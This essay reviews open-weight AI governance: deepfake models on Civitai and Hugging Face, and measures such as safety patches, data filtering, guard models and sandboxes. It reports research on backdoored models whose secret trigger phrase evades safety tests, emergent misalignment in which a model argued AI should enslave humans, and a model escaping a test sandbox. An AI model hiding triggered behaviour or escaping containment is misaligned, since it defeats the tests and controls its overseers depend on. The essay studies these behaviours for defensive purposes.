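Licence counts are weak evidence of what developers believe. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with contributors to an open-source deepfake project, whose software could put one person's face on another's body in a video. The contributors cared about its misuse, and the main example they had to consider was non-consensual pornography.

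Two beliefs limited how responsible they felt. Free software traditionally lets anyone run a program for any purpose, so restricting its use seemed to go against open source. They also thought somebody else would build the technology if they stopped. This second belief is close to the first premise of harm reduction, that the activity will continue whatever anyone does. Health workers treat that premise as a reason to step in, but a developer can just as easily use it to justify doing nothing.

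The contributors still had some influence over their own community because they could refuse technical help to people with abusive aims and keep such projects out of their discussions. This peer norm hinders abusers when the software is difficult to use, but much less once the software is easy or another forum will help. Widder and colleagues also distinguish harms caused by how software works from harms caused by how people use it. Open code lets outsiders find and fix the first kind but does little to prevent the second. The interviews covered one project, and its contributors had an obvious reason to describe themselves as responsible, so the interviews are better evidence of what such developers say than of what the norm achieved.

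### Civitai before its ban

The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the May 2025 ban on models of real people at Civitai, an image-model site. Its members mostly share adapters, small files that add something to an image model, such as an art style or one person's face.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found 33,804 adapters of real people, about 15% of all adapters on Civitai in January 2025. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with nearly 15 million downloads. It also found that 96% of 2,083 hand-labelled deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face depicted women. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

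The site prohibited suggestive images of real people but let members post models that could generate them, provided the sample images were decent. This rule kept the site's own pages respectable but did little to protect the women the models were made to depict, because most of the harm would happen after people downloaded the models.

Civitai took its rule against photorealistic depictions of minors more seriously. Hawkins and colleagues found no model that broke it, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material. Wagner and Cetinic examined training captions and found that 5.6% of popular models with readable captions had tags that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. The tags come largely from an anime site, so these could mostly be models for drawings, which the rule would not cover. Civitai's strictest rule may therefore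 have worked well, but only for photorealistic depictions.

Few members made much money from real-person models. The 34,439 models had earned about $1,500 in tips in total, or roughly four cents each. Status may have been a stronger motive, since Civitai ran a leaderboard for people who made celebrity models. One user had uploaded 975 models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one.

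Members could also pay for work through "bounties". Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They identified 323 that asked for deepfakes, 289 of them depicting women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but a model made for an apparently innocent request can later be used to make sexual images.

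Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but members kept posting them. Ghosh and colleagues did not report how the number changed, so the ban may have reduced such requests without ending them. The site's notice asking for respectful images of real people appeared on 86% of the innocent-looking deepfake requests but only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58%).

Ghosh and colleagues describe one case in which members tried to enforce a norm themselves. Several people questioned the ethics of a request, and the requester replied that the photographs showed their wife. Nobody could check this, and the woman could not confirm or deny it. The exchange suggests that some members cared about consent, but they could do little beyond asking.

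### What the ban changed

The complete ban came from outside pressure rather than a change of heart among members. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai acted because of pressure from payment processors. Wagner and Cetinic note that the announcement was mainly about complying with regulations and included little about ethics.

Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. These uploads are clear evidence of displacement, but they equal about 15% of the number that Wagner and Cetinic had counted on Civitai that January. Some of the other 85% may have moved to smaller sites or private chats, and anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it.

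The ban may still have reduced harm. A teenager who could once find a model of an actress by typing her name might not know where to look on Hugging Face, which has far more models and no "Celebrity" tag. To measure this, researchers would need download counts for the 5,000 models before and after the move, and ideally reports from victims. Nobody seems to have published either. The ban's effect would also be hard to isolate, because it was a single event with no similar site for comparison, and better image models were appearing at the same time.

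The users who matter most for harm reduction are those who followed the models to another site. If only the most determined users did, the ban protected many potential victims but left a smaller group that is harder to influence. A warning on Civitai could have reached casual users before the ban, but few of those who went looking for the models elsewhere would have been open to persuasion.

### Hugging Face's policy and its removals

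Hugging Face's written policy was stricter than Civitai's. Hawkins and colleagues quote its ban on "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which seems to cover nearly every model of a real person. They still found almost 200 deepfake models on the site in December 2024, before the move from Civitai. Lin and colleagues say the company generally acted only on user reports.

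Reports did not always bring quick results. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* said that the 5,000 models were still available more than a week after 404 Media revealed them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that, in an earlier case, Hugging Face removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden.

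The pattern continued in 2026. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that Hugging Face also hosted tools for making fake nude images of members of Congress. In July, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined "Spaces", demonstrations that let visitors run a model in their browser. Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) relays its findings that seven of the nine leading image tools would undress a woman in response to a plain request and that only 3% of the tools had any moderation. The AI Forensics report is probably the one that the European Commission was examining that month.

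The findings on Spaces are the most damaging for the company because it provides the computers that run the models there, so it could filter requests much as a closed AI service does. This rules out the usual excuse for weak moderation of open-weight models, that nobody can control a file once someone has downloaded it.

In November, Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while leaving many others in place. He adds that Hugging Face's moderation matters more now that the chip company Nvidia has bought the platform. A wealthy owner with a reputation to protect might enforce the policy more consistently, but it could equally decide that uncensored models bring in users.

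These cases show that a user could not have learned the rules by watching what the company removed. They do not show what share of violations the company catches, because journalists and campaigners collected them while looking for failures, and nobody outside the company knows how many models it removes without publicity.

### The case for uncensored models

Defenders of uncensored models do not see most of this as a failure of moderation. Eric Hartford, who develops such models, set out the best-known version of their argument in a 2023 essay. He argued that companies train refusals that reflect their own culture and politics, and that people elsewhere should be able to have models that reflect theirs. He also argued that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a violent character, and that a program on someone's own computer should do what its owner asks.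 Finally, he said people can more easily add their own safeguards to a model that does not already contain somebody else's.

The measurements partly support this case. In the 10a Labs data, 37% of the applications were general chatbots and another 16% were tools for processing documents. A lawyer who needs a summary of a murder trial has good reason to want a model that will not refuse to discuss violence. Lin and colleagues found that 3,446 models, or 30% of their total, advertised adult role-play. Much of that is presumably fiction that adults write in private, with nobody else involved.

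The argument about ownership is strong when only the owner can get hurt, but it does not extend to a model that helps someone attack a hospital. Even role-play has limits, since Lin and colleagues describe a commercial service that hosted prompts about child sexual abuse. Hartford's practical argument would be stronger if people commonly added their own safeguards after removing the original ones, but none of the studies measured how often they do.

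Defenders of uncensored models are right that using one is a poor sign of bad intentions. A programme that treated every user as a potential criminal would insult most of them and lose the chance to influence the rest. A narrower norm, such as one against sexual images of real people, avoids this problem because someone can support it and still oppose model refusals in general.

### Scoring the communities

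The comparative studies and case histories suggest seven conditions under which self-governance tends to last. The table scores how well each condition is met among people who make and share uncensored text models, mostly on Hugging Face, and among people who shared image models of real people on Civitai. The scores are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence might change one or two.

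| Condition | Uncensored text models | Real-person image models |
|---|---|---|
| Members feel the harm | Partly | No |
| Breaches are visible | Partly | Partly |
| Someone controls a needed resource | Partly | Partly |
| Exclusion costs something | For a few members | For a few members |
| Accidents are reported | No | No |
| A safer substitute exists | For some users | For few users |
| An outside threat is credible | Weakly | Yes, against hosts |

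Community members feel some harms themselves. A person who trusts bad medical advice from a text model may suffer for it, and everyone has a reason to dislike malware in model files. But models of real people harm the women they depict, while the people who make the models gain status.

Some breaches are visible because anyone can see an upload, and Civitai's tags made real-person models easy to count, but how people use models is private. Four-fifths of visible restrictions are gone after three steps, so members may also be unable to tell whether an upload breaks its original licence.

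Hosts and redistributors control resources that open-weight communities need. Hosts can remove a model, and three redistributors supply half of the repackaged copies. But Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on other hosting sites too, and Civitai's users quickly found another host.

Exclusion hurts a redistributor with thousands of models and a long queue of requests, because they have a reputation to lose. But most producers have posted only one model and could return under a new name.

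Neither community keeps a record of who got hurt, whereas skydivers at least record how many people died. Researchers have counted uploads, downloads and requests, but these counts don't measure injuries.

Safer substitutes exist for some uses. A model that refuses less often but still declines to help with crimes might satisfy a novelist or a lawyer. Someone who wants pictures of an invented person does not need pictures of a real one, but a user who wants sexual images of a particular woman will not accept a substitute.

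**An outside threat is credible.** Running an uncensored text model is usually legal, so its users have little to fear. But payment firms and regulators threatened Civitai, which then changed its rules. The threat applied to the company, not its individual members, some of whom moved their models elsewhere.

Neither group fully meets the two best-supported conditions, visible breaches and control of a resource, so a lasting norm against harming outsiders is unlikely to develop without help from hosts. These people can cooperate despite the low scores. The largest redistributor has handled thousands of public requests, which takes patience and shared expectations about how to ask and who does the work. As in the warez scene, they have so far cooperated mostly on supply.

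## Experiments on protective measures for open-weight users and fine-tuners

People who fine-tune a model on recipes or legal letters rarely want to change how it responds to requests for malware. Many would presumably accept help keeping its safeguards if doing so took little effort or money. Researchers have tested several kinds of help, and some developers have altered their models before release. Most of the experiments measured how models answer test questions, so they are better evidence of what a measure can do than of how many people would use it.

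### Safeguards lost by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a widely used, benign collection of instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 requests that the developers' policies prohibit and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harm. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on 100 deliberately harmful examples raised the share much more, to 80% for Llama-2 and 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

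Fine-tuning may overwrite what a model learned in safety training, or it may teach the model to comply with any instruction. Qi and colleagues also found that changing the weights in larger steps made the loss of safety worse, so carelessly chosen settings can do extra damage.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, ran a similar experiment on four newer models and up to five subjects, for 16 combinations in all. The share of harmful requests that the models refused, averaged over seven tests, fell in 15 of the 16. Training on mathematics lowered this refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered it by between 26 and 44. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and by 64.5 in another, from 78% to 14%, so a hobbyist can't predict the loss from the subject of the training data.

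Laboratory recipes may not be typical of what people post online. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public derivatives of a small Llama model. They report an average loss of 4.9 points on safety, but that includes Meta's own version from before its instruction training. The other seven models lost 3.1 points on average, ranging from 14.2 points worse than the original to 6.2 points better. One of the seven had its refusals deliberately removed and still scored only 1.9 points lower, so the safety score may not be very sensitive in a model this small. A group of Qwen derivatives showed no average loss of safety.

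Results for medical models are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 of them with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven had fewer safety violations and seven did not, the split expected by chance.

Fine-tuning on as few as 100 benign examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). Screening the training data for toxic text doesn't prevent this, because benign examples contain none.

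### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, training a model to behave badly at one task can make it behave badly at unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues (2025) with the finding. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some argued that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and an open-weight coding model trained in the same way gave them about 5% of the time.

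The effect almost disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to teach a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code. Including a legitimate reason for bad examples in the data may therefore be a simple precaution for anyone who has to train on them.

Changing the training schedule looks less promising as a precaution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well while clearly preserving good behaviour elsewhere. They could use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers, which might help testers choose which questions to test.

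Later training on harmless material seems to repair only some of the damage. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a damaged model wrongly described a picture as a skydiving scene, and its answer got a misalignment score of 95. After the extra training, the model gave a judgemental and stereotyped answer that scored 55.

### Keeping or restoring safeguards

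The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to the Alpaca dataset, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies that received the worst grade fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. At best, the refusals undid a little under half of the damage from fine-tuning, and adding more than 250 made little difference. Qi and colleagues suggest that open-source training tools could mix in such examples by default, which would make the tools a safer substitute, as factory-made rocket motors were.

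Seth and colleagues compared three stronger remedies. The first is a patch, which adds a correction to the finished model:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (safety-trained weights − original weights).

The bracket is the change that extra safety training makes to a copy of the original model, and α sets how much of that change to add. The calculation takes seconds and requires no training data. The second remedy is to repeat the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects the safeguards. This takes hours and requires the fine-tuner's own data. The third, unlearning, trains the finished model further to stop it from producing harmful answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused with the best method of each kind.

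| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Patch | Constrained training | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 80% | 78% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 8B, law | 80% | 52% | 73% | 94% | 83% |
| Llama 8B, code | 80% | 51% | 71% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 3B, code | 78% | 14% | 68% | 89% | 99% |

The patch is the weakest of the three when the damage is severe, but it may be the most useful in practice because a redistributor could apply it to someone else's model. Han and Takahashi designed theirs for this purpose, calculating it once for a family of models and packaging it as a small file that anyone can attach or remove. It raised the average safety score of the Llama derivatives by 8.5 points, with little effect on harmless requests or general knowledge. It also made the Qwen derivatives safer, but with more needless refusals and a greater loss of ability.

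These are good results, but a model with a very high refusal rate may also be refusing reasonable requests. A remedy can ruin the model for its intended purpose. One that Seth and colleagues tried reduced a mathematics score to zero. Most of the methods are far from routine for a hobbyist, and Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model works only if people downstream choose to adopt it.

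### Testing the finished model

Testing a derivative before posting it can show whether it needs repair, but choosing a test is difficult because results can vary widely between benchmarks. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics was much less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another. Seth and colleagues found that the same medical derivative refused 80% of harmful requests on one test and 22% on another.

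General tests can also miss the harm that matters for a particular use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusals on general tests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts about fair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that relied on traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. All four fair-lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have had only 24 prompts, and refusals may have fallen from two to none. The rise in biased answers is harder to attribute to chance. Even after repairs, 83.3% of the answers were biased, still more than before fine-tuning, and the people at risk were loan applicants, who would never see the test results.

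Safety tests can miss harmful behavior that a fine-tuner has deliberately hidden. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave replies with the worst safety grade to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the request contained a secret phrase. A host that required every upload to pass a safety test would catch many careless fine-tuners but miss anyone who prepared a model this way.

### Filtering data before release

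Every remedy so far depends on the person who modifies the model. A developer can avoid this dependence by removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Users don't have to install or agree to anything, and people who want the hazardous knowledge receive the same model as everyone else.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In one version they removed all of these, about 8% of the training data, and in another they used a small classifier to keep some harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on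 general tests.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models still resisted learning it. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid those safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, so filtering also protects against fine-tuners removing protections by accident.

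But 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a search tool would supply much of what filtering removed. No defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

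Filtering training data works better on knowledge than on behaviour. To answer a technical question about a virus, a model needs specific facts that appear in relatively few documents, but it can write an insult without any rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite mixed results from attempts to filter out toxic text. Adding material may change behaviour more effectively than removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic text to the original training data and found that this improved a model's alignment, with only a marginal effect on general ability.

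### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI applied data filtering to a far larger model, the successor to Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's trained refusals did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when government agencies tested it. Kimi K3 scored 32% on NIST's test of exploit development.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training. The model's ability to hack increased with that training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that nobody had intended to teach it to hack. The skill came from security material in general training data and from security exercises among its practice tasks. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish, but kept ordinary coding tasks.

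The company then measured the difference. It gave each version the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and counted how often the model could take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
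| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, before the data was removed (never published) | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that training had added to the score, or about five-sixths. It was still a much better hacking tool than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

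Filtering probably achieved less here than in the biology experiment because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program, find a mistake and test a fix has most of what it needs to exploit the mistake. The filtering also came late, because Moonshot started from a model that had already finished its original training.

Moonshot also had a modest aim, which was to avoid extending the absolute frontier of cyber capability with open weights, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It succeeded by that standard, because its model did no better on the test than DeepSeek's. This is a marginal-risk argument, and its usual weakness is that small increases in risk can accumulate.

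### Guard models

Guard models, the filters that screen another model's inputs or outputs, can work well in tests. In its developers' tests, reported in 2024, the open guard model WildGuard cut the success rate of attempts to trick a chatbot from 79.8% to 2.4%. The UK AI Security Institute considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, though anyone who runs the model can easily disable them.

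Nobody seems to have measured how many private users run a guard model, or how much harm it prevents when they do. Even the lending study included a filter in its final system without reporting the filter's separate effect.

False alarms may be one reason to expect low adoption of guard models. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a guard model catches nine of them but also blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It will block about 200 harmless requests and nine harmful ones, so roughly 96% of its blocks will be mistakes. A business with legal duties might accept that, but a hobbyist writing a crime novel would probably soon switch it off.

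### Safer files, malware scanning and isolated agents

Some measures protect users from the models they download. For years, most people saved models with pickle, a Python format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, stores only the weights and a description of them, so loading the file does not run code. Using it takes almost no extra effort, and the files often load faster.

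Even so, Kellas and colleagues found in 2025 that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Many older models and programs depend on it, so a user who refused all pickle files would lose access to useful models. Redistributors who convert models to GGUF, the usual format for running language models on ordinary computers, also help, perhaps unintentionally, because GGUF does not use pickle either. Neither safetensors nor GGUF protects against a flaw in the program that reads the file, or changes what the model says.

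Hosts also scan files for malware. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and flagged 51,700 models, or about 3.7%. Many of those files were only suspicious, so the share that would have harmed anyone must be smaller. Kellas and colleagues found that scanners also missed some models already known to be malicious. Scanning still protects people who have never heard of pickle, but changing the file format removes the danger more reliably.

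Agents can run commands and change files, so they need a different kind of protection. A user can run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and websites it can reach. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the damage stays inside the sandbox. This protection works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how the model used a configuration flaw to reach the internet during a test. Professional testers had built that sandbox, and a hobbyist is more likely to make such a mistake.

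Sandboxes are convenient as well as safe, which should help adoption. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing its coding agent cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. But fewer requests also mean less supervision by the user, so more depends on the sandbox being secure, which is a reason to watch for risk compensation.

### An experiment with model cards

Better information might be the easiest protective measure to offer. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few experiments on real users of a model host. They chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face with little or no documentation. A researcher on the team who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for them, each taking about 40 minutes. The team then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

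Weekly downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change among the controls. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by only 2.2%, almost exactly as much as in the control group. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the first batch, but this is unconvincing because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads. With so few models, chance could account for much of the difference between the batches.

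The study measured popularity, not safety, and a rise in downloads could increase total harm. By the break-even rule, a card that raises total use by 29% must cut the average harm per use by 22% (0.29 / 1.29) to keep total harm unchanged. Total use may have risen by less, since some of those users may have switched from other models. A warning about misuse could also have a different effect from a helpful description. The experiment does show that a host can change what visitors see and compare the results with less than an hour's work per model.

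### Matching measures to harms

A few of these measures work like harm reduction services. Testing a derivative resembles drug checking, since both tell people what is in a product whose label they can't trust, and the benefit depends on what they do with the result. A safer file format, like a sterile syringe, removes a route of infection without changing the activity. A sandbox is closer to a seat belt, which limits the damage from a crash but doesn't prevent it.

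A drug-policy measure similar to data filtering had less encouraging results. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, reformulated the pill to make it harder to crush and inject. Like filtering, this changed the product for everyone and needed no cooperation from users. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but Alpert, Powell and Pacula found in 2018 that many users had switched to heroin, and that heroin deaths rose most in states where OxyContin misuse had been common.

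Researchers have not evaluated any service that closely resembles guard models or model cards. In the table, "casual misuse" means misuse by someone who uses a model without modifying it and gives up if it refuses. A "determined attacker" is someone willing to modify the model, except in the row on files, where it means someone who uploads hidden code.

| Measure | Accidents | Casual misuse | Determined attacker | Counterpart |
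|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals mixed into training, or a patch | Prevents or repairs some | Slows it if the derivative's maker cooperates | No effect | None |
| Testing after fine-tuning | Finds many | Little effect | No effect | Drug checking |
| Filtered training data | Missing knowledge stays missing | Slows it | Slows it if good data is scarce | Reformulated painkillers |
| Guard model | Catches some | Slows it while switched on | No effect | None |
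| Safer file formats | Not relevant | Not relevant | Blocks one route | Sterile syringes |
| Isolated environment | Limits damage | No effect | No effect | Seat belts |
| Model card | Not measured | Not measured | No effect | None |

Safer files can stop even a determined attacker because the victim is the person loading the model, who has every reason to use them. When the user is the attacker, only filtering still works at all, and that user can choose any available model. Someone who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly too weak at hacking can download DeepSeek's model instead, so one developer's restraint protects outsiders only to the extent that the makers of comparable models also show restraint.
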